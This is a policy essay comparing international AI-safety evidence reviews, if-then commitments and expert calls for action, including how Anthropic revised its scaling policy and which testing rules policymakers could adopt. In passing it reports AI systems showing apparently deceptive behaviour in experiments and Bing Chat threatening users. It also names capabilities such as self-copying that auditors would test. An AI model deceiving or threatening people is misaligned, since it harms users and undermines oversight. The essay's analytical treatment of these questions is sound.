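Applying Rawls to AI policy takes some care because he was writing about the basic institutions of a democracy whose citizens share a moral commitment to the principles themselves. Sunstein notes that Rawls was interested in people who agree on abstractions but disagree about particular cases, the reverse of Sunstein's own interest. Rawls's test of whether an agreement would survive a shift in power is still useful, because a company that accepts limits on AI while it trails its competitors might not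 accept them once it leads.

Critics can object that agreements like these are shallow and break as soon as someone has to settle the details. Sunstein concedes that incompletely theorized agreements have "obvious disadvantages". Rawls himself gives perhaps the best argument for the objection. He writes that agreement on principles of justice is "worthless" unless people also agree on how to reason and assess evidence when applying them, because otherwise they have no agreed way to tell whether anyone has met the principles. A red line has the same weakness if governments accept it without agreeing which tests would show that a system had crossed it.

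Vague agreements can still be a useful start. Sunstein (2007) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* that agreement on abstract phrases such as freedom of speech is crucial to writing constitutions, while agreement on particular practices is crucial to living under them. Courts work out what the constitutional phrases mean, but AI red lines have no equivalent, so the objection to vagueness is more serious for them.

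### Making an expensive measure conditional

If-then commitments impose the burden of a measure only if a specified event occurs. In the *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues call automatic triggers of this kind politically feasible despite disagreement about the pace of AI.

The decision rule shows why this might work. Suppose testing for a dangerous capability costs 0.5 units, and people have to pay for the expensive measure only if the tests find that capability. The expert who puts the danger at 0.1% expects to pay 0.5 for testing plus 0.1% of 50 for the measure, or 0.55 in total, for an expected benefit of 0.9. The expert who puts it at 10% expects to pay 5.5 for a benefit of 90. Both should now accept the measure, though they disagreed about it when they had to pay for it at once. The expert who puts the measure's cost at 200 should accept it too, since the expected cost is 0.5 plus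 10% of 200, or 20.5.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The *tripwire*, the capability that triggers the promise, is an AI system's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer whose model has this ability may release it only in ways that reliably prevent such people from getting the advice, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. If the developer can't do these things, it should not release or even keep the model. Karnofsky expects this to appeal even to people who think the capability may never arrive, since if it doesn't, the promise should require little more than running tests.

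The value of the promise depends on how accurate the tests are. If the tests miss the capability half the time, the sceptical expert's expected benefit falls to 0.45, which is less than the cost of testing. If they raise a false alarm one time in a hundred, the expected cost rises to about 1.05, and the sceptic should also withdraw support. The expert at 10% would still accept the deal in both cases.

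Karnofsky acknowledges that good tests are hard to design. The ideal experiment would ask novices to make and release a real weapon with the model's help, which is out of the question. Having them do comparable laboratory work with a harmless substitute would be safer, but it is slow and expensive. Most developers were instead using quick tests that are easier than the real task, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these tests is probably harmless, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous.

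Safety cases have no tripwire, but Bengio and colleagues defend them on the same ground, arguing that a sceptic should expect most of them to be short. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies often combine tripwires with safety cases. Their safety frameworks commonly call for a capability test before the company adds safeguards, and for an analysis of the remaining risk or a safety case afterwards.

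### What happened to Anthropic's thresholds

The AI company Anthropic adopted the first policy of this kind in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. By this measure, the agreement on the form of the promise succeeded.

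The companies agreed much less about its content. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which compared company policies and found no common threshold for a dangerous capability. Each company can also revise its policy alone. The new laws do not fully close this gap because, as Anthropic (2026) describes them, they require developers to create and publish their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

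In the same February 2026 announcement, Anthropic explained why it was replacing much of its policy. It had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, this would help persuade other companies and governments to act. But the thresholds proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question either, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

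Unclear test results are the worst case for the decision rule. Suppose the tests show only that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The expected benefit of the expensive measure is again 90, so the experts who put its cost at 50 and 200 disagree again about whether to take it. Making the measure conditional on test results only postpones their disagreement if the evidence turns out to be unclear.

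Besides ambiguity, Anthropic blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over regulation, and said that the strictest requirements were very hard for one company to meet alone. Some of the policy did work. In May 2025 the company introduced stronger safeguards to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, even though it was unsure whether they had crossed the threshold. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and replaces some hard commitments with public goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still keeps the industry recommendations in a separate section.

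The change also revealed that supporters had understood the original promise differently. In the comments on Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the forum LessWrong, one reader recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Another said the change broke a meaningful promise. Karnofsky, who had argued for the revision, replied that he had always expected such commitments to work by leading to regulation, and that he had written about "escape clauses" from the start. His 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment does suggest that a company could reserve the right to stop complying if a rival that had made no such promise was close to building a more capable model.

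Both sides had supported the same policy, but one saw it as a binding promise to pause and the other as a prototype for a law. They didn't have to choose between these views until the company changed course. An escape clause would also fail Rawls's test, because the company would be promising restraint only while its rivals are not about to overtake it. Such a promise may be sensible for a company in a race, but it is a modus vivendi.

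Some critics think the conditions have already been met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that people writing such promises in 2020 would have wanted a pause if AI systems showed what looked like deceptive behaviour, which some now have. Nobody made that promise, and a person in 2020 might have chosen a poor condition, since deception in a contrived experiment is much less alarming than deception in ordinary use. But the argument does show that people who set a tripwire may be tempted to decide, once a system reaches it, that they put it in the wrong place.

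An if-then commitment makes safeguards compulsory only after someone shows that a model is dangerous, so unclear evidence favours release unless the developer chooses to be cautious. A safety case instead requires the developer to show that the model is safe, so unclear evidence counts against release. Anthropic has admitted that it could no longer make a strong argument for low risk from its models' capabilities. Under a safety case, it would then have to show that its safeguards were good enough. People would still disagree about how much proof to demand, but the decision would no longer wait for them to agree that the model was dangerous.

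## Which kind of document wins wider agreement?

If experts can support an action without agreeing on the danger, a call for action could win as much agreement as a review of the evidence. Nobody has run a controlled comparison. Such a test would give the same findings to two similar groups of experts, ask one group to endorse the findings alone and the other to endorse them with recommendations, and count the refusals in each. Existing documents differ in subject, date and authorship as well as in whether they recommend action, so comparisons between them are rough.

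"Wider agreement" is also ambiguous. It can mean more supporters, supporters from more countries with more varied views, or firmer commitment to the text. The evidence reviews clearly lead only in the range of countries and views, partly because they ask for little commitment. Support for calls to action varies much more and seems to depend mostly on what they ask for.

### Numbers, spread and commitment

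| Document | People | Where they come from | What taking part commits them to |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | 96 experts | Nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, plus other experts | No part of the text |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | Over 100 experts | Nominees from 29 countries and the same three organisations, plus other experts | No part of the text |
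| UN Panel's Preliminary Report | 40 members | 37 countries | Broad agreement with the findings |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Over 100 contributors | 13 countries | Broad agreement on research priorities |
| *Science* paper | 25 authors | Institutions in six countries | The whole text |
| IDAIS Oxford | 19 signatories | China, North America, Europe | The whole text |
| IDAIS Beijing | 24 signatories | China, North America, Europe, Singapore | The whole text |
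| IDAIS Venice | 31 signatories | China, North America, Europe, Singapore | The whole text |
| IDAIS Shanghai | 32 signatories | China, North America, Europe | The whole text |
| IDAIS London | The four founders and others | Several countries, including China, the US, Canada and the UK | The whole text |

The documents with the most participants required the least of each person, so it is hard to say whether 100 contributors represent more agreement than 32 signatories.

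The IDAIS signature counts also overstate the size of the group. The published lists for the first four meetings contain 106 signatures but only 58 people. Six signed every time: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR AI, and Fynn Heide, who runs the Safe AI Forum. The Forum organises the meetings, so Heide's signature is little evidence of outside support, and neither are those of three more Forum staff who signed in Venice. The IDAIS page on FAR AI's website adds Zhang and the computer scientist Dawn Song to the Venice list, which would bring it to 33.

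The signatory lists do not show who declined to sign. Six of the nineteen Oxford signatories, including the computer scientists Ed Felten and Roger Grosse, appear on none of the next three lists. They may have disagreed with the later texts, been busy or not been invited. Agreement on the UN Panel is easier to judge because its membership was fixed before drafting began, and all 40 members approved the result. But they had all volunteered for a UN assessment of AI, so probably few of them thought the exercise pointless.

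The *Report* draws on a much wider range of countries. Its advisory panel includes nominees from Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Chile, Mexico, India and Indonesia, whereas no signatory of the first four IDAIS statements lists an institution in Africa, Latin America or India. The IDAIS lists better represent both sides of the divide between China and the West, which is the divide that matters most for the red lines. Almost half of the Shanghai signatories work in China.

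They also include people from Chinese AI companies, who are harder to find in the latest evidence review. Zhipu AI reviewed the 2025 edition, but Bengio lists no Chinese company among the industry reviewers for 2026. Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing statement, and the company, now called Z.ai, has endorsed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Zhipu may not have been invited to review the second edition. Still, the example shows that a company can endorse a call for governments to restrict its products even when it is missing from a document that places no demands on it.

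The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) is an intermediate case. Its contributors include a Huawei scientist and a member of Japan's AI Safety Institute, which suggests that advice about research, which does not ask governments to regulate anyone, can win agreement across the same divides.

### Who appears on both sides

Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Russell and Zhang found describing the evidence compatible with calling for action. They worked on both editions of the *Report*, co-wrote the *Science* paper, signed the Shanghai statement and endorsed the *Global Call*.

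The senior advisers as a group are more informative. The 24 in the 2026 edition include Hinton, Yao, Russell and Zhang, as well as the economist Daron Acemoglu, whom the organisers of the *Global Call* name as a signatory on their website. The other 19 are not on that list or the first four IDAIS lists, and none of them co-wrote the *Science* paper. Some of them probably disagree with the demands, but others may never have been invited to sign, so their absence does not show that all 19 refused.

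An evidence review can include people from both sides of one of the field's main disagreements, as the *Report* did. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world gradually, are among the clearest examples. Kapoor was a writer on both editions, and Narayanan was a senior adviser to both. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, informally reviewed the 2026 edition.

Ali (2025), in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, quotes Kapoor as saying that contributors to the 2025 edition held "wildly different opinions". Kapoor also complained that debate had shifted from evidence towards "speculation and existential risks". Hinton has publicly warned about those risks. The two could work on the same text because Kapoor's section, on openly available models, did not depend on Hinton's forecasts. It compared the risk from these models with what people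 could already do using existing technology, such as looking up the same information on Wikipedia.

Neither Kapoor nor Narayanan appears on any of the first four IDAIS lists, among the *Science* authors or among the names the *Global Call* organisers display. Their absence fits the idea that prescriptions drive people away, but the two have no general objection to recommending policy, as their joint essay in *Asterisk* shows.

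A call for action can also lose supporters who object to the factual claims that come with its demands. The Oxford signatories, for example, had to accept both that AI may pose an existential risk within decades and that developers need independent auditors. Someone who wanted the audits but doubted the risk could not sign only the part about audits. The *Asterisk* essay avoided this problem by listing the measures its writers agreed on and explaining separately why they disagreed about the future.

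### Who is missing from the evidence reviews

The United States is the most important absence from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The 2025 edition lists nominees from 30 countries, including Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce, and the 2026 edition names only the other 29. Bengio's web page for the 2026 report also gives the number as 29, so the list is complete.

According to Bengio, US officials commented on earlier drafts but declined to put their country's name to the final version. The Commerce Department gave no reason. The officials may have disliked something in the text, or the decision may have been part of a wider retreat from international agreements, since the United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in the same winter. If the second explanation is right, leaving out recommendations could not have secured US support.

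The US objection to the UN Panel was more explicit. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) records that 117 states voted to appoint the 40 members, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The US representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", an objection to the UN's role in AI that did not depend on the Panel's findings.

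Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The other 72 UN members did not vote, so the 117 votes in favour came from about 60% of the membership. This is a large majority, but smaller than the resolution's adoption without a vote in 2025 would suggest, and the vote took place before the Panel had published anything.

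Some scientists are missing too. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Hinton, and has dismissed fears that AI will threaten humanity's existence. He is not a named contributor to either edition of the *Report* and signed none of the first four IDAIS statements. Bengio and colleagues can describe his view in a review without his help, but they cannot count him as agreeing with the review.

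### What surveys of experts show

Surveys are better evidence in one respect, because the researchers know how many people they asked. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues sent 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society a questionnaire with 50 statements about what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. Of these, 51 people (55%) replied, and on average they agreed with every statement.

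For each of five measures, 98% of respondents agreed that companies should adopt it: assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, commissioning outside audits, restricting how people may use a model, and red-teaming. Even if all 41 people who did not reply had disagreed, about 54% of those invited would have supported each measure.

This is strong evidence that prescriptions do not always divide experts. But Schuett and colleagues chose the sample from people they considered leading experts on the subject, who were probably more concerned about AI safety than the average researcher. The statements also did not mention trade-offs, and it is easier to agree that companies should commission audits than that they should do so even if it delays every release by six months.

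A later survey asked a more descriptive question. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts which of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of large-scale risk, such as threats to critical infrastructure. The experts gave the highest ratings to risk assessments and outside audits before release, and to sharing reports of safety incidents. More than 60% agreed that each would be effective against all four kinds of risk.

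That is a majority, though well short of 98%. The two samples were different, so the gap proves little by itself. But it is consistent with people supporting a measure they are not sure will work, perhaps because trying it seems better than doing nothing. If so, more people could agree on an action than on the finding meant to justify it.

AI researchers disagree widely about the size of the danger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, with a response rate of about 15%. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A document that put the chance above or below 10% would therefore have contradicted the estimates of around half of them.

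Yet about 70% of the same researchers thought society should give more priority to AI safety research, so they agreed more about this action than about the danger. They were much more divided over whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity. More than a third preferred faster progress, about a third preferred slower progress, and the rest preferred the current speed.

More safety research and slower progress are both prescriptions, but research received more than twice as much support. This is probably because few respondents would have to pay for the research themselves, while slower progress would affect their own work and delay whatever benefits they expect from AI.

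In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found a similar pattern among 111 AI experts. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control and the other saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent, but 78% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. All of these surveys are at least a year old, and the experts may have changed their minds as AI has advanced.

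### Petitions

An open call for action can attract far more supporters than an evidence review, since signing takes a minute. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* called in one sentence for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. It does not specify who should act or how, so a company could endorse it without changing anything.

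The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025 is somewhat more demanding, because it gives governments a deadline. By its own count, more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations support it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. Supporters include Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN Panel; Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about what language models can do; Kate Crawford, best known for work on AI's present harms to society and the environment; and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

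One reason for this breadth is that signatories do not have to endorse any particular red line. The *Global Call* gives examples, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, and leaves the choice to later negotiations between scientists and diplomats. The Beijing statement listed five specific lines and had only 24 signatories. It came from a small, private meeting, so nobody knows how many others would have signed, but it seems unlikely that all 300 supporters of the *Global Call* would accept the same five lines.

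The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, also from 2025, asks for much more. It calls for a ban on developing AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that such systems will be safe and controllable. One copy of the page lists 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. A later list of the institute's open letters shows 134,015, so the total has probably grown.

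These numbers are much larger than those for any expert document, but most of the signatories are members of the public. Their signatures show that many people want a ban, but not what share of the public or of experts does. When the statement came out, its supporters ranged politically from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The three company heads who had signed the 2023 sentence were not among them.

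The ban also depends on a descriptive consensus that does not yet exist. Someone, presumably a body like the UN Panel, would have to decide whether scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe.

Prescriptions can also unite organisations that agree on little else. Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping people in charge of AI, include the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Progressive Democrats of America, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The *International AI Safety Report* has no comparable range of political and religious groups, partly because its organisers sought expertise.

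Signatures from inside the AI industry may mean more because the signatories could be putting their employers' plans at risk. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. They warn that once AI automates AI research, its capabilities could grow faster than people can understand or control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this kind of research.

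The employees want governments and companies to be able to slow down, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. As with an if-then commitment, people who disagree about the pace of AI can support the request. One signatory comments that the plan would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse", which suggests that some signatories would oppose particular ways of carrying it out.

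### Governments' declarations

A government's signature reflects its country's interests and alliances as well as its officials' view of the facts, so ministers may decline to sign a text that their own scientists support. Declarations from the AI summits are prescriptive, though usually in very general terms.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration calling for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical and safe, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It* reports that US Vice President Vance argued that regulation could "kill a transformative industry". Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* notes that the British government gave no explanation at first. A spokesperson then said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough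 to address national security.

The two governments therefore had nearly opposite complaints. Vance feared too much regulation, while the British wanted a more concrete text. A vague declaration can lose support both from people who think it does too little and from people who think it does too much. The British government had published the first full edition of the *Report* less than two weeks before the summit, so in this case it supported the evidence review but not the declaration.

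The United States shows that the pattern can also run the other way.

| Date | Document or event | What it asks of governments | US position |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | *International AI Safety Report*, first full edition | Nothing | Had a nominee on the advisory panel |
| February 2025 | Paris summit declaration | General principles | Did not sign |
| February 2026 | *International AI Safety Report*, second full edition | Nothing | Declined to be named |
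| February 2026 | Appointment of the UN Panel | To approve the members | Voted against |
| February 2026 | India summit declaration | General, voluntary promises | Signed |
| Summer 2026 | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | To discuss policy | Took part at working level |
| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Outside testing and shared alerts | Did not sign |

In February 2026 the United States stayed out of one evidence review, voted against the panel that would write another, and signed the India declaration, which contained promises. We would expect the opposite if governments objected mainly to being told what to do. A better explanation is that US officials cared about which institution produced a document and what they were likely to give up by supporting it, and the India declaration gave them little to object to on either count.

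The summit declaration's wide support may even be a bad sign. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* reports that the Indian government delayed the release by a day to collect more signatures. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises" and argued that US support showed the industry approved of it.

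The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, argues in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that governance focused on security risks might be more practical than a broad consensus. France tried something like this in November 2026. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a call for shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

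That is a tenth as many countries as signed in Paris in 2025, and China signed then but not this time. More may join later. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so strict demands do not explain the low number of signatories. Weak wording helped the India declaration but was not enough for this one, perhaps because France invited a smaller group or because neither the United States nor China wanted to join a French initiative.

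Governments may also want different things from the experts who draft these texts. Before the UN's Global Dialogue in 2026, organisations and governments sent in more than 1,500 submissions. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, most groups ranked safety first. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries develop and use AI themselves. Many of them could accept everything in an evidence review about the dangers of AI and still think a declaration about safety puts the wrong subject first.

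## Which kind of document gives policymakers more to act on?

A text that most governments accept may still not help an official draft a law. A useful text makes clear who should do what or helps the official choose between options, and there should be some sign that people have used it. The calls for action are better at assigning tasks. The evidence reviews ought to be better at helping people choose, but evidence about which safety measures work is so limited that their advantage is small. People have used both kinds, though it is hard to show that either led to a law or company policy that would not have existed otherwise.

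### Outside testing of the most advanced models

All of these documents bear on whether people outside an AI company should test its most advanced models, so they can be compared fairly directly on that question.

In July 2026, the members of the United Nations Panel wrote that AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly receive the results developers choose to share. Medicines and aircraft undergo independent assessment, and the members wrote that without something similar for AI, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". They cite the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* for this point. Bengio led both the Panel and the report, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

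Bengio and colleagues write in that *Report* that no standard outside audit exists to check whether companies keep to their own safety frameworks. There is also no established way to check, before a model's release, a developer's decision that its risks are acceptable. Outside red teams can notice things that a company's own testers miss, but they often have limited access.

Neither group may recommend policy, so neither concludes that governments should require outside testing.

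In the *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues had already called on regulators to give auditors access from the start of a model's development. They criticised rules under which companies only report the results of voluntary or loosely specified tests shortly before release. They wanted auditors to check, among other things, whether a model could copy itself, break into computer systems or make pandemic pathogens widely accessible. In the IDAIS statement, the Venice signatories asked states to require audits before release by third parties with enough access to a developer's staff, systems and records to verify its claims.

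| Document | Content on outside testing | What an official could do next | What the official would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | No standard outside audits exist, and testers with little access miss flaws | Ask developers what access they give outside testers | Whether to require outside tests at all |
| UN Panel's Preliminary Report | Companies design most of their own tests, and independent assessment is at an early stage | Make the case for funding a national or regional testing institute | What powers the institute should have |
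| *Science* paper | Regulators should require deep access for auditors from the start of development | Draft a clause on access | Who chooses and pays the auditors |
| IDAIS Oxford | Governments should require independent audits above some level of capability | Put audits on the legislative agenda | Nearly all the details |
| IDAIS Venice | States should mandate regular testing, and independent audits before release | Draft a clause on access and timing | Who chooses and pays the auditors |
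| IDAIS Shanghai | Developers should have to carry out safety tests and red-teaming | Draft a duty to test | Whether the testers must be outsiders |
| IDAIS London | Governments and developers should agree on capabilities that trigger testing before release | Open talks with developers on thresholds | The thresholds |

The *Science* paper and the Venice statement are clearly the most specific about who should do what. A legal drafter could turn either description of access into a clause. But neither text specifies who should choose and pay auditors, what qualifications auditors need, or how long a release should wait for them. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors have a reason to be lenient, and if governments pay, they need to find the funding.

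The Venice signatories partly say what should happen after a bad result, since their proposal would let independent experts block further training or release.

An official may also have to choose between relying on developers' own reports, setting up a state testing institute, requiring private audits and demanding safety cases. The signatories and the *Science* paper argue for the measures they prefer and seldom compare them with others. The main exception is the *Science* paper's argument for safety cases.

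The evidence reviews contain more that helps policymakers decide what to do. Bengio and colleagues report in the 2026 edition that red-teaming results depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attacks they try and what tools the model can use. Some researchers question whether the results are reproducible at all. An official could reasonably infer that one round of outside red-teaming is a poor basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. The UN Panel's members write that even in most advanced economies, governments lack the technical staff to keep up with AI, and that national and regional safety institutes may help. A small country could take this as a reason to share an institute with its neighbours.

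But nobody could rank the four options from the reviews, because there is limited evidence on how well any of them works in practice. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani (2025), who helped to write the *Report*, separates producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus. He calls the *Report* the best synthesis available for AI policy, but argues that AI scientists have no established process for working out where they agree on policy. He wants NeurIPS, the field's leading research conference, to provide one. The UN Panel, which did not exist when he wrote the paper, cannot fully fill this gap because its members may not prescribe policy either.

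### The evidence dilemma

An official might accept that developers shouldn't evaluate their own systems and still think the evidence is too weak to justify a law. That official faces the evidence dilemma, in which acting early and waiting are both risky. The UN Panel's members put more weight on the risk of waiting than Bengio and colleagues do. In their executive summary, they warn that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to make the decisions that depend on it.

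Evidence about AI arrives late for several reasons. The best systems improve from month to month, but major laws usually take years. Developers can keep private much of what they know about the data they used, what went wrong during development and how their models did on internal tests. Tests also become less useful over time, because models sometimes memorise the published answers, and once every leading model scores close to 100%, a test can no longer show which one is more capable.

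Acting early also has drawbacks. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it works on an answer. A model could therefore stay below the threshold and still have the abilities that worried policymakers.

A calculation with invented numbers shows when it makes sense to wait. Suppose a danger, if real, would cause a loss of 1,000 units. A strict rule costs 50 units and prevents the loss if governments adopt it in time. If they wait for proof, there is an 80% chance that the harm comes first. Spending 2 units on requirements for reporting and outside testing would bring proof sooner and cut that chance to 30%. With or without these requirements, governments that wait adopt the strict rule if proof arrives in time. The table gives the average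 total cost of each choice.

| Probability that the danger is real | Adopt the strict rule now | Wait for proof | Require evidence, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 50 | 40.5 | 18.8 |
| 40% | 50 | 324 | 136 |

Requiring evidence has the lowest expected loss if the probability of the danger is between about 0.4% and 14%, so people with very different views of the danger could support it. Waiting is the best option below that range, and the strict rule is the best above it.

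The result depends heavily on how much the evidence requirements achieve. If they only cut the chance that harm comes first from 80% to 75%, they are the best choice only between about 4% and 6%. Someone who expects companies to meet a reporting rule with useless paperwork has good reason to prefer one of the other choices.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Since 2024, several politicians, investors and academics have called for "evidence-based" AI policy. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the safety bill SB 1047 and argued that the state's approach should rest on empirical evidence and science. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that policymakers should adopt "highly committal" policies only for risks that "meet a high evidentiary standard".

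Evidence-based policy sounds hard to oppose, and Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) admit in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that being against it sounds awful. They do want evidence, but they argue that the available evidence has gaps, that no one should mistake those gaps for signs of safety, and that a high standard of proof therefore favours doing nothing.

Some of the gaps exist because companies do not publish what they know. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never publicly explained the technical and organisational choices behind it, so other researchers could not learn from them. Other gaps exist because some problems are hard to measure. It is fairly easy to stop a model from making openly prejudiced statements, but subtler biases persist and are harder to detect.

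Casper and colleagues also point out that a record without disasters is poor evidence about disasters that have never happened. The space shuttle *Challenger* had made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986, and they think these successes led engineers to neglect warnings.

They argue that industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. A doctor who testified to the US Congress about tobacco in 1965 and a scientist who argued against climate action in 1990 both said that the evidence did not yet justify acting. These cases show that such arguments can be misused, but not that people who make them about AI are wrong. Scientists already had a great deal of evidence that smoking kills when the tobacco industry was still calling for more, whereas for some of the gravest AI risks researchers have mainly models, laboratory studies and theory.

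The more useful part of the paper distinguishes two kinds of rule. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and *process* regulation limits how they go about it. In food regulation, for example, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce evidence and usually cost much less.

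They list 15 goals for process regulation, including registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having an independent third party assess a developer's systems and report its findings, its methods and the access it had. They expect developers to object that the evidence these rules produce could lead to stricter laws later. They reply that it would lead to stricter laws only if it persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

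Bommasani and a larger group of co-authors have since made their own case for policy that builds evidence. They agree that groups such as the tobacco industry have used calls for evidence to justify inaction. They recommend that governments act while evidence is being gathered, by encouraging tests before release, requiring major companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring what happens after release and protecting outside researchers from legal threats. Most of these are process rules, and several are close to items on Casper and colleagues' list.

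So the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, and Bommasani and Casper have worked together in the writing group for the 2026 *Report*. But Bommasani's group wants policymakers to *incentivise* testing before release, with the help of trusted outsiders, while Casper and colleagues think governments can *require* it.

Casper and colleagues have the better argument here, because companies have a reason not to look for problems. They quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a design flaw may help the other side in court. A developer that documents dangers only when it chooses to can avoid creating such records, and a modest incentive may not persuade it otherwise. Casper and colleagues probably understate the burden on developers, though. They call the extra paperwork from registering a model "practically negligible", which may well be true, but giving outsiders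 deep access to an unreleased model is slower, more expensive and riskier for trade secrets.

Their distinction also shows which laws the present evidence can support. A law that requires an independent assessment and a published report is a process rule. The findings that companies' own tests are weak are enough to support it, for anyone who thinks the information is worth the cost. A law that forbids release until independent experts approve, as the Venice signatories suggested for the most capable models, is substantive and needs stronger evidence, including evidence that the experts' judgement is reliable.

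### How people have used the evidence reviews

Showing that someone cited a document is easier than showing that the document changed anything. To show that it caused a policy, one would need evidence that policymakers read it, that it came early enough to matter, and that they would not have adopted the policy without it. Hardly any of the known cases meet this standard.

The *International AI Safety Report* is timed to international AI summits. Its organisers published the first full edition shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, and the British government planned to showcase the second at the India summit a year later. But Bommasani notes that in Paris the US vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Although the scientists delivered the evidence on time, it had little visible effect on what the most important government there wanted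 to discuss.

There are better signs of influence on legislation. In August 2026, Brookings, a US think tank, published a summary of a closed discussion among policy specialists. It states that California's SB 53, a 2025 law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, draws on the *Report* and on an expert report the state commissioned. According to participants, the *Report*'s division of risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks also appears in Chinese AI law and is shaping how people in China track risks.

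The summary does not name the speakers or quote the laws, so this is fairly weak evidence, but it suggests that legislators used the *Report* more as a vocabulary and a list of concerns than as a source of solutions. A shared vocabulary is useful because countries that classify incidents differently cannot easily compare them. A text without recommendations could not be expected to contribute much more to a law.

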